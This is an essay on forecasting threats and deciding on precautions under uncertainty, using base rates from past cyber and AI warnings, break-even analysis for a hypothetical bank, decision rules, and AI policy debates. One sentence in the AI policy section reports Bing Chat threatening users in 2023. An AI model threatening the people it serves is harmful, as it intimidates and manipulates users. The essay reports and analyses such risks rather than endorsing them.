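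The downside was that researchers who wanted to study the full model had to wait nine months. The delay could have prevented misuse while it lasted, but it cannot explain why no major campaign using GPT-2 became known after November. The warning about this model was therefore not borne out. OpenAI's broader worry about where such models were heading looks much better founded today, because people now use far stronger successors for fraud and propaganda.

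Before the 2024 elections, many people predicted that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) would mislead voters on a large scale. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Governments passed laws against election deepfakes and technology companies promised to label or detect them, but nobody has added up what these measures cost.

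In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a worldwide database kept by *WIRED* and found that half were not deceptive. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. *Reason* reported that no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply.

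Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they had some stake in the result. Their database also contains only cases that somebody noticed, and the cost of making a fake is weak evidence of how many voters believed it. But other evidence points the same way. The best-known American case, a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice, took 20 minutes and $1 to make, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* noted that nobody repeated it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the major false stories of the campaign's final weeks.

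Fear of punishment may have prevented some deepfakes. The consultant behind the robocall faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, to limit legal and reputational risks. But the forecast was not borne out, and it is doubtful that more deepfakes would have changed much, since major falsehoods spread without AI.

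### What the count gives

One of the seven warnings was borne out (WannaCry), three were not (BlueKeep, GPT-2 and the deepfakes), and three cannot be judged either way (Conficker, Log4Shell and Shields Up). The share borne out is therefore between 1 in 7 and 4 in 7, or 14% to 57%. This range differs for narrower classes of warning.

| Reference class | Borne out | Not borne out | Undecidable | Range |
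|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven warnings | 1 | 3 | 3 | 14–57% |
| The five cyber warnings | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20–80% |
| Warnings about a particular software flaw | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25–75% |
| Warnings about attacks that spread by themselves through Windows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33–67% |
| The two AI warnings | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The June 2026 statement could belong to several of these classes, because cyber security agencies issued it but it is about what AI will be able to do. A sceptic could reasonably choose the AI warnings and get a base rate of 0%, while someone at a security agency could just as reasonably choose the cyber warnings and get up to 80%. The 0% is weak evidence because it comes from only two warnings, and a forecaster who is right half the time has a one in four chance of being wrong on both. It is better to report the rates for several classes than to argue about which class is right.

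The definition of the event matters just as much. If any harmful use of the thing warned about counts as the event, then the fake anti-virus software, the attacks using BlueKeep, the Log4Shell ransomware and the Biden robocall all qualify, and the rate rises to 5 in 7, or 71%.

Seven cases is also a very small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 58% for 1 in 7, and from 18% to 90% for 4 in 7, so the record is compatible with almost any probability. That may be too vague to guide decisions about some measures, but others are worth taking even if the probability is at the low end.

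These figures are for harm somewhere, but a bank needs to know the risk of harm to itself. Even WannaCry locked only 34 of 236 trusts (14%) out of devices and disrupted 80 (34%). If other attacks spread about as widely, an organisation's own risk ranges from about 2% (14% of 14%) to about 19% (34% of 57%). An organisation that has already patched is at the lower end of that range or below it.

### Why the count can mislead

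Choosing these seven warnings breaks the first rule of the method, since anyone who picks famous cases already knows how they ended. Routine warnings that came to nothing are forgotten. After WannaCry, health service leaders asked boards to confirm that they had acted on all 39 alerts that NHS Digital had sent between March and May 2017. At least two of these concerned the flaw that WannaCry used. The attack was the largest to hit the health service, so none of the alerts about other flaws had led to anything as big by the time the National Audit Office reported. By this count, about 5% of alerts came before a disaster, well below 14%, the low end of the range for the famous cases. A list of warnings also omits attacks that nobody warned about, so it cannot be used to estimate how often harm comes without warning.

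Prevention biases the count in the other direction, because averted threats look like false alarms. An institution deciding whether to act needs to know how often harm follows when people do nothing, but the record mostly shows what happened when many people acted. Where the data exist, comparing organisations that acted on a warning with similar ones that did not is more useful. Such a comparison might have settled how to count the Log4Shell warning if someone had collected the data.

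AI is changing what attackers can do, so past frequencies may understate the present risk. BlueKeep apparently did limited damage because reliable attack code was hard to write. Epoch AI found a clear jump in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks, so a similar flaw could be much more dangerous today. But Log4Shell was very easy to exploit and still seems to have done less damage than experts expected, so lack of skill is not the only thing that holds attackers back.

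An institution can keep the record and adjust explicitly for this change. Suppose it judges that better AI has doubled the odds that a warning comes true. Odds of 1 to 6 become 2 to 6, and odds of 4 to 3 become 8 to 3, so the range for all seven warnings moves from 14–57% to 25–73%. The doubling is a guess, which data on exploitation in 2026 can help check. But it moves each end of the range by at most 16 percentage points, while the three undecidable cases alone create a 43-point spread.

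## How likely the threat must be before action pays

Based on the seven past warnings, an organisation's own chance of harm seems to lie between about 2% and 19%. Whether that range is too wide to act on depends on which protective measure the organisation is considering buying. A bank, for example, can compare the range with the measure's break-even probability, which it calculates from the measure's cost, its effectiveness and the size of the loss.

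### The cost-loss rule

The simplest version of the calculation comes from weather forecasting. *Predictability and economic value*, a text from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, traces it back to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose a town can grit its roads before a cold night for $20,000, and that ice on ungritted roads causes $200,000 of accidents and delays. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. Doing nothing costs L if ice forms, which is pL on average, where p is the probability of ice. Gritting is therefore cheaper when C is less than pL, or:

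p > C/L

Here C/L is 10%. Over 100 nights with a 15% chance of ice, gritting every time costs $2 million, while never gritting costs about $3 million. Over 100 nights with a 5% chance, never gritting costs about $1 million, so the town should not grit on those nights. The town doesn't need to know whether tonight's chance is 15% or 50%, because it would grit either way.

This rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss and has no other use. Most security measures prevent only part of a loss, and many are useful even if the threat never comes. The fuller version therefore adds r, the share of the loss that the measure averts, and B, the benefit it brings even without the threat. The expected costs are:

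- Acting: C − B + p(1 − r)L
- Not acting: pL

The two are equal at the break-even probability, p*:

p* = (C − B)/(rL)

If B is zero and r is 100%, this reduces to the weather rule. If B is at least as large as C, p* is zero or less, and the measure is a no-regret measure, worth buying even if nobody ever attacks.

The share r should include only what a measure adds to existing protection, which is often less than its seller suggests. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) cites a study of security in shopping centres. Reporting suspicious packages was the cheapest measure and cut the risk by 60%. Searching bags at the entrances was costly and inconvenient, and cut it by only 15%.

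### The example bank

A hypothetical bank receives a warning about AI-enabled attacks. It will lose $40 million if such an attack hits in the coming year and the bank has taken no new precautions. It can afford one of two packages of protective measures.

The general package is faster patching, tighter access control and better backups. It costs $2 million and saves the bank $1.5 million whether or not an AI-enabled attack occurs, because the bank has fewer ordinary breaches and spends less time repairing systems. It also halves the loss from an AI-enabled attack.

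The targeted package costs $3 million and returns nothing unless the attack comes. If the attack takes the expected form, which it does in four cases out of five, the package prevents 90% of the loss; otherwise it prevents none. On average, it prevents 72% of the loss from an attack (0.8 × 90%).

| | General package | Targeted package |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $2 million | $3 million |
| Benefit without the threat (B) | $1.5 million | $0 |
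| Average share of loss averted (r) | 50% | 72% |
| Average loss averted if the attack comes (rL) | $20 million | $28.8 million |
| Break-even probability (p*) | 2.5% | 10.4% |

The general package averts less of the loss, but its break-even probability is much lower because it recovers most of its cost. If no attack comes, the bank loses only $0.5 million, which makes the package a low-regret choice.

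In millions of dollars, the expected net benefit is 20p − 0.5 for the general package and 28.8p − 3 for the targeted one. The targeted package pays for itself when p is above 10.4%, but the general package has the higher expected net benefit until p reaches 28.4%.

The general package is worth its cost across nearly all of the 2–19% range, and the targeted package is never the better choice. If better AI has doubled the odds that such warnings come true, the range becomes roughly 4–25%, and the general package is still the best choice throughout. The record behind these figures is limited, but the bank can choose between the packages without knowing where in the range the probability lies.

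A bank that distrusts the record can estimate p itself by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack. Suppose it puts the chance that criminals obtain the capability this year at 80%, the chance that they then attack this bank at 20%, and the chance that the attack succeeds at 25%. The result is 4%, which is enough to justify the general package but not the targeted one. These figures are invented, but anyone who disagrees with the result has to say which of the three probabilities they would change.

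The thresholds that AI developers publish for dangerous capabilities are little help with this estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for instance, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, which a bank cannot compare with a probability such as 2.5%. The paper proposes Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events and update them as evidence arrives. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* offers a precedent. It combined a model of terrorism risk with a break-even analysis of a US rule on travel documents at land borders.

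### Break-even analysis in US security rules

US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and White House guidance recommends break-even analysis when they cannot put a value on important benefits. Security agencies use it often because they rarely know how likely an attack is. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) collects many examples.

In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule to control sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bombers can turn into an explosive. The rule would cost about $95.5 million a year. The Department based its estimate of the loss from an attack on the Oklahoma City bombing. It valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each and added direct costs such as replacing the building, for a total of about $1.35 billion. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. A proposal for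 card readers to check port and ship workers' identity cards would cost less, at $26.5 million a year, and assumed an average loss of about $3.5 billion, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one attack every 130.9 years.

These figures are for attacks prevented, not attacks attempted. If the ammonium nitrate rule stopped only half of bombings, it would break even only if one would otherwise happen every seven years. Leaving r out of the calculation means assuming that the rule always works.

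The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) applied the method to cyber attacks in November 2024, when it proposed security requirements for railways and pipelines. The requirements for freight railways would cost $98.2 million a year.

| Loss from one incident | The freight rail rule breaks even if it prevents one every |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 years |
| $10 billion | 102 years |
| $20 billion | 204 years |

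The TSA judged the scale of an incident using an industry estimate that a nationwide rail shutdown would cost more than $2 billion a day. At that rate, a $20 billion incident means a shutdown of up to ten days. The TSA concluded that the rule's benefits were likely to justify its costs. Its break-even tables show how much the rule would have to prevent for that to be true, but they give no evidence that it would, because they don't estimate how often such incidents would happen or how many the rule would stop.

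Critics have found the same gap elsewhere. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) noted that the White House's methods, including break-even analysis, do not inherently address the link between a rule and its expected benefits. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, complained that the TSA's analysis of airport body scanners did not estimate how much the scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack. It thought the analysis read like a justification for a decision the agency had already made.

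### When the answer is "no"

Break-even analysis can also count against a measure. Mueller and Stewart estimated that annual US spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed, generously in their view, that the extra money cut the risk by half. They then calculated how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any counterterrorism measures, for the spending to break even:

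- 300 attacks like the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, at $500 million each;
- or 30 attacks like the London bombings of 2005, at $5 billion each;
- or three attacks like 11 September every four years, at $200 billion each.

Mueller and Stewart compared these figures with 54 known cases since 2001 in which Islamist terrorists had planned or committed violence inside the United States. The attackers had killed 19 people in twelve years, and few of the foiled plots could plausibly have caused $500 million of damage. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the increase was probably too large.

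The record could be mild because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that police usually publicise the plots they stop, and that there were few plots even in the months after the attacks, before the new measures took effect. Their reply is reasonable, although plots abandoned early may leave no trace.

The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank where Mueller is a senior fellow, made a similar argument in terms of lives. Valuing each life at $15 million, it calculated that domestic counterterrorism spending would have to prevent some 4,800 deaths a year to break even. Islamist, far-right and racist terrorists together had killed about 12 or 13. That count doesn't show how many people would have died without the spending, but breaking even would mean preventing more than 99% of those deaths, which is hard to believe.

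The same method gave a more favourable result for the FBI. Its counterterrorism work cost about $3 billion a year, and if it cut the risk by 90%, it would pay for itself by countering one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some readers will find that rate plausible, while others will treat 11 September as an aberration. A reader's view of the FBI's budget therefore depends on how often they think such attacks would occur, which the method cannot settle.

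### What break-even analysis can settle

Sunstein, who oversaw US regulation at the White House from 2009 to 2012, defends break-even analysis but thinks it works best when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. If the lower bound is above the cost, the agency can go ahead without a precise estimate. If it has no bounds, it can compare the benefit with something that already has an accepted value, such as a statistical life. Sunstein concedes that if this fails too, the analysis may be little more than a hunch, though it would still identify the missing information and let others challenge the assumptions. In a separate *Yale Law Journal* article, he recommends the method to financial regulators while accepting that it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis.

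In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) doubts that people who cannot estimate a probability can reliably put bounds on it. Officials may dismiss disasters they have never seen, especially if their colleagues do the same. Farber's examples include failures to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons and that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. A break-even figure might then make a guess look more reliable than it is.

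Farber also warns against asking only whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, p*. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 70% chance that its true risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 10%. The risk is then probably below the general package's break-even point of 2.5%, but the bank should compare p* with the average risk, which is 3.7% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%). The package is therefore worth its cost.

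An institution can also calculate how effective a measure must be to break even. When the US Justice Department wrote rules against prison rape, it had an estimate of the number of victims but did not know how many the rules would protect. It calculated that the rules would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total. Sunstein approved of the approach but wanted the Department to explain why it expected the rules to achieve at least that much. If the example bank is confident that p is 10%, the targeted package must avert 75% of the loss to break even, slightly more than the 72% the bank expects. The general package must avert only 12.5%.

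### How much the guesses matter

The break-even probability is only as good as the figures that go into it, and the bank has to guess several of them.

| Assumption | General package: p* | Targeted package: p* | Targeted is the better buy above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.5% | 10.4% | 28.4% |
| Loss is $20 million | 5.0% | 20.8% | 56.8% |
| Loss is $80 million | 1.3% | 5.2% | 14.2% |
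| General package averts 25% of the loss | 5.0% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Targeted package averts 50% of the loss | 2.5% | 15.0% | Never |
| General package returns $1 million | 5.0% | 10.4% | 22.7% |
| Loss is $20 million, both packages avert half as much, and the general one returns $1 million | 20.0% | 41.7% | 90.9% |

Halving either L or r doubles the break-even probability, p*. For the general package, p* is also very sensitive to B, because the package's net cost is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the package returns $1 million instead of $1.5 million, p* doubles, and if it returns nothing, p* is 10%. A security team that wants the package has a motive to overestimate B, so someone else should check the estimate.

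The last row is the most worrying because its changes, none of them extreme, together raise the general package's break-even probability eightfold, to just above the top of the 2–19% range. The bank should therefore recalculate p* with pessimistic values of B, L and r. If the package still pays at the lowest probability anyone seriously defends, the decision is easy. If it doesn't, the table shows which guess to check first. For example, the bank would learn more about r from a recovery exercise than from another report on AI.

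### Very large losses

Almost any precaution appears worthwhile if the assumed loss is large enough. Sunstein considers a rule meant to prevent a financial crisis. The rule might cost $300 million to $5 billion, and estimates of the loss from a crisis run from $150 billion to $51 trillion. With the highest cost and the smallest loss, the rule has to reduce the probability of a crisis by one in 30 to break even, which Sunstein admits seems high for a single rule. With the lowest cost and the largest loss, one in 170,000 is enough. These thresholds differ more than 5,000-fold, so the analysis can support almost any conclusion.

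This problem is worst when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare disasters account for much of the average. Suppose that 1% of successful attacks would destroy the example bank, at a cost of $4 billion, and the rest would cost $40 million. The average loss is then about $80 million, and both break-even probabilities halve. But if a salesman uses $4 billion as the loss in the formula, the targeted package seems to pay at a probability of only 0.1%. The bank should compare that 0.1% with the probability of a ruinous attack, not with the probability of any successful attack, which is a hundred times higher.

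Leaving out the disasters would also be a mistake, because here they make up half of the average loss. If nobody can say how bad or how likely the worst case is, the bank can't calculate a reliable average loss. It needs a rule that doesn't depend on averages, such as limiting its regret.

The formula also assumes that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average costs over the long run. This suits a town that grits its roads every winter. It also suits a bank's ordinary losses fairly well, because the bank makes many such decisions and the results average out. But a bank can't recover in later years from a loss that closes it, so it can be sensible to pay more than the formula justifies to avoid one.

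### Losses that fall on others

A firm that counts only its own losses will protect itself too little. In a cyber security rule for ports and ships, the U.S. Coast Guard (2025) quoted the White House's economic advisers, who argued that no single private entity bears the full cost of a cyber attack. The Coast Guard gave the example of a 2017 attack that cost a global shipping company nearly $300 million. Other businesses also lost money as deliveries failed and trucks waited at ports, and those losses are much harder to add up.

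Suppose an attack on the example bank would cost its customers and other banks a further $40 million, and the targeted package would avert the same share of that loss as of the bank's own. Including these losses lowers the package's break-even probability from 10.4% to 5.2%. At a probability of 8%, the bank would expect to lose about $0.7 million by buying the package, while the bank and the others together would expect to gain about $1.6 million. The bank would have no financial reason to buy it, but a regulator may have good reason to require it or help pay for it.

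The regulator should also ask whether the attackers would move on to a less protected bank, because the package would then prevent much less harm to the banking system than to the bank that bought it.

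## Choosing when no probability can be defended

Break-even analysis works only if people can agree whether the threat is more or less likely than the break-even point. The example bank compared its packages with a range of 2–19%, but that range comes from seven old warnings, and a critic could fairly object that none of them resembles an attack by a 2026 AI model. The bank would then face deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on which model to use to estimate them.

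The bank could pick a number anyway. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) calls this "incredible certitude" when the number rests on assumptions that nobody can support. He blames incentives, because the public is impatient for solutions and rewards simple analyses that end in a clear recommendation. He would rather researchers report the range of outcomes that the data and credible assumptions allow, and decision-makers use a rule that works with a range. Several such rules exist, and they lead to different choices about what the bank should buy.

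| $ million | Cost if the attack comes | Cost if it does not | Regret if it comes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 25.8 | 0 | 25.8 |
| General package | 20.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| Targeted package | 14.2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

### Maximin

Under maximin, a decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad. John von Neumann proposed the rule for games against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to decisions in which the only opponent is nature. The bank's worst outcomes are the costs in the first column, so maximin favours the targeted package. Cyber attackers are intelligent opponents, but most want money and can choose among many victims, so they don't fit the assumption behind maximin that an opponent is trying to do one bank as much harm as possible.

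The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, imagines two people who find a plastic bag in a park, one of whom offers the other a bet. The person who accepts pays a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with "R.H.S." written on it in green ink, and otherwise receives a million pounds. A follower of maximin has to refuse, because accepting could lose them a penny. Under maximin, the bank would likewise still prefer the targeted package if its price tripled to $9 million and the chance of an attack were one in a million.

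Maximin doesn't always favour precaution either. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares an existing policy with known results to a new one with uncertain results. In its model, it is always possible that the new policy will turn out worse, so maximin means keeping the old one whatever the evidence shows.

### Minimax regret

*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) introduced a less pessimistic rule, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of the choice made and the best result available in the situation that arose. If the attack comes, the bank's lowest possible cost is $14.2 million, with the targeted package, so doing nothing has a regret of 40 − 14.2 = $25.8 million and the general package has a regret of 20.5 − 14.2 = $6.3 million. If no attack comes,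 the lowest possible cost is zero, so the targeted package has a regret of $3 million, its full price. These are the largest regrets for each option, so a bank following the rule buys the targeted package.

Expected value favors a different choice, the general package, if the attack has a 5% probability. The expected cost is then $1.5 million with the general package, $2 million with no package and about $3.6 million with the targeted one.

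The two rules lead to different choices because minimax regret doesn't weight the two situations by how likely they are. Compared with the general package, the targeted one saves $6.3 million if the attack comes and costs $2.5 million more if it doesn't. That is a good trade if the two situations are about equally likely, but a bad one if the attack has a one in 20 chance. The targeted package has the lower expected cost only if the probability of an attack is above 28.4%. A bank that refuses to name a probability but buys the targeted package to limit its regret is therefore acting as if the probability were at least that high.

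Minimax regret is also odd because the choice can depend on options that nobody picks, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes. Suppose a manager suggests scrapping some existing defences, which would save $4 million but raise the loss from an attack to $60 million. The bank rejects the idea, but scrapping the defences would have been the best choice if no attack came, so the targeted package's largest regret rises from $3 million to $7 million. The general package's largest regret stays at $6.3 million, so the bank should now buy that package instead.

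Savage himself lost faith in rules of this kind. A later edition of his *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistical school he was criticising. The economist Klaus Nehring defends the dependence on other options, arguing that a choice meant to hold up across many possibilities legitimately depends on its context. His defence is fair when the other options are real, so a bank that uses the rule should remove the options it would never take before calculating regrets.

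### A probability hidden in the table

The cost of $14.2 million is an average based on a four-in-five chance that an attack takes the expected form. A bank that can't defend a probability of attack can hardly defend that figure either. Without that figure, the table has three situations.

| $ million | No attack | Attack in the expected form | Attack in another form | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
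| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 40 | 33 |
| General package | 0.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| Targeted package | 3 | 7 | 43 | 22.5 |

Maximin and minimax regret now both favour the general package. The targeted package looked safe only because the average hid its worst case, in which the bank spends $3 million on protection that fails and then loses $40 million.

An older rule, usually credited to Laplace, gives every situation the same probability and then compares the options by expected value. It has a similar weakness. The probability of an attack should not depend on how finely someone divides up the table, but under this rule it does. With two situations, an attack has a probability of one half and the targeted package is cheapest, but with three, the probability rises to two thirds and the general package is cheapest.

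Schwarz describes a proof by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that no rule for choosing without probabilities can meet five conditions that all look reasonable. Minimax regret violates the condition that adding an option should not change how two others compare. Maximin looks only at the worst case, so it violates the condition that an option that is never worse than another and sometimes better should be preferred. Laplace's rule violates the condition that splitting one situation into two should make no difference. The other two conditions are that preferences should not run in a circle and that swapping two situations should not matter.

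Philosophers dispute some of these conditions, so the proof doesn't show that every such rule is bad. Schwarz goes further and concludes that people should use probabilities, even vague ones, and thinks they always can. This seems right for a bank, which can surely defend a probability of "less than 50%" even if it can't defend 5%.

### A range of probabilities

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by Gilboa and Schmeidler, offers a rule for someone who has a range of probabilities. A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg motivates the rule. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people avoid the bets with unknown odds, preferring to bet on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The first preference implies fewer than 30 black balls and the second implies more than 30, so no single probability of drawing black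 fits both.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities, C, works out each option's expected utility under every member of the set, and judges the option by the lowest:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here f is the option, u measures how good an outcome is, and E_P is the average under the probabilities P. The rule is the same as expected value when C contains a single probability, and the same as maximin when C contains every probability from 0 to 100%.

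Each of the bank's options costs more as an attack becomes more likely, so the rule uses the top of the range, 19%, for all of them. At that probability, the expected cost is $7.6 million for doing nothing, $4.3 million for the general package and $5.1 million for the targeted one. The general package is the cheapest, and would remain so until the top of the range passed 28.4%.

This is also the rule's weakness, because whoever sets the top of the range decides the result. A security team that wants the targeted package only has to argue that 30% is conceivable. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed discarding probabilities with too little support before applying the rule. This is a partial remedy, because people may still disagree about how much support is enough.

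*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is better under every probability in the set from one that is better only by the worst-case rule. The general package is better than the targeted one at every probability in the 2–19% range. It is better than doing nothing only by the worst-case rule, because it costs up to $0.1 million more when the probability is below its break-even point.

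### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems in which people dispute even the range of probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures instead of agreeing on a forecast. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, change it and test it again, aiming for one that does acceptably well in almost all of those futures. Planners have used the method for long-term decisions, such as how to supply water in a changing climate.

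The bank can do a small version of this in a spreadsheet. Suppose it tries attack probabilities of 2%, 10% and 19%, each with losses of $20 million, $40 million and $80 million. Of the nine combinations, the general package is cheapest in six, doing nothing in two and the targeted package in one. More usefully, the general package's expected cost is never more than $0.9 million above that of the cheapest option, while the gap reaches $2.7 million for the targeted package and $7.9 million for doing nothing. The bank also learns that the targeted package would be a better choice than the general one only if the probability multiplied by the loss exceeds about $11.4 million.

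But the result depends on which futures the analysts include, and the method has no rule for when to stop adding them. An option that does best in six of nine futures also doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of being right, since nobody has said how likely each future is. In practice, people using the method argue about which futures to test instead of about one probability. That argument is usually easier, because people who disagree can each add their own futures.

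### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Under its weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments endorsed this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong version requires anyone who wants to do something new to prove first that it is safe.

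The weak version of the precautionary principle rules out a bad argument but doesn't tell the bank which package to buy. Sunstein objects to the strong version because precautions have their own risks, so a ban on unproven risks forbids the precaution as well as the activity. Under that ban, the bank could not patch faster, because a badly tested update might bring down its payment systems, or keep patching slowly, because an attacker might get in first.

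Strong precaution can also prevent people from learning that a threat is imaginary. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might spread and convert all the natural water on Earth. Scientists kept experimenting despite the warning and soon showed that polywater did not exist.

The strong version makes most sense when one option is much riskier than the other, for example when one releases something new and irreversible and the other leaves a working system alone. Few of a bank's choices are like that, but some of a government's choices about AI might be, which is one reason the argument over evidence is fiercer in AI policy.

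### How much evidence AI policy should demand

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most capable AI models. He wanted AI rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar for evidence favours some risks over others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Harms that are hard to measure, or that have never happened before, leave little evidence until it is too late. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also exploited calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

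Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register models or report incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had one each.

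Opponents say that the paperwork would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, and that if the reports persuade lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. The second answer is better. However, most of the 15 measures would produce evidence about models rather than about attackers or losses. Incident reporting would do the most to supply that missing evidence.

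Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined the election deepfakes, instead criticize the probabilities that forecasters give for AI causing human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that these forecasts have none of the three. A probability for a large asteroid strike can be justified because physics links these rare events to the many small impacts on record.

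Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts (12%) was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take about a hundred million forecasts to reveal the error of a forecaster who is otherwise perfect but never gives any event less than a 1% chance.

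They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom because of such figures. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and in later work they have argued for resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm. The bank's general package applies the same approach within a private institution. The bank can still use probabilities without contradicting their argument, because it concerns public policy and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. Forecasts of cyber attacks can also draw on a much better record of past cases than forecasts of extinction can.

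In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, law professor Tokson (2024) points out that governments have long acted on risks they could not quantify, such as climate change and pandemics. He defends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, where a new technology brings a real chance of catastrophe. He also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of its components: that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that the less capable species dies out. Each component has some precedent. For example, humans have driven many species to extinction.

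The appeal to history is strong, but the multiplication adds little, because if reasonable people put each of the three components anywhere between 20% and 80%, the product can be anything from about 1% to 51%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, well above the 3% median in the tournament. Maximin supports regulation only if the worst case without it is worse than the worst case with it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, in which case Tokson's rule might favour leaving development unrestricted.

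But that belief is a confident claim about an uncertain future. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know it if nobody can estimate the risk. They can answer that whoever wants to restrict others' freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a principle about the legitimate use of state power, and better forecasts would not resolve a disagreement about it.

### Two attempts at a middle course

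After the veto, Newsom asked for expert advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any particular bill. It accepts that policy should follow evidence, but counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would cause extensive damage. But physicists had a tested theory of the bomb, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no such theory for AI, so the comparison makes AI forecasting look stronger than it is.

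Its history of the internet makes a more persuasive case against waiting for proof. Researchers were pointing out security weaknesses in the 1970s, when the network was small. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines online, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Even then, policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the underlying design alone, and many of the flaws became too entrenched to remove later.

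Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what existing technology already allows. They also favour independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harm after AI systems are released. Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article on evidence-based policy by Rishi Bommasani and others for vague milestones and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. The two groups now largely agree on what governments should do first.

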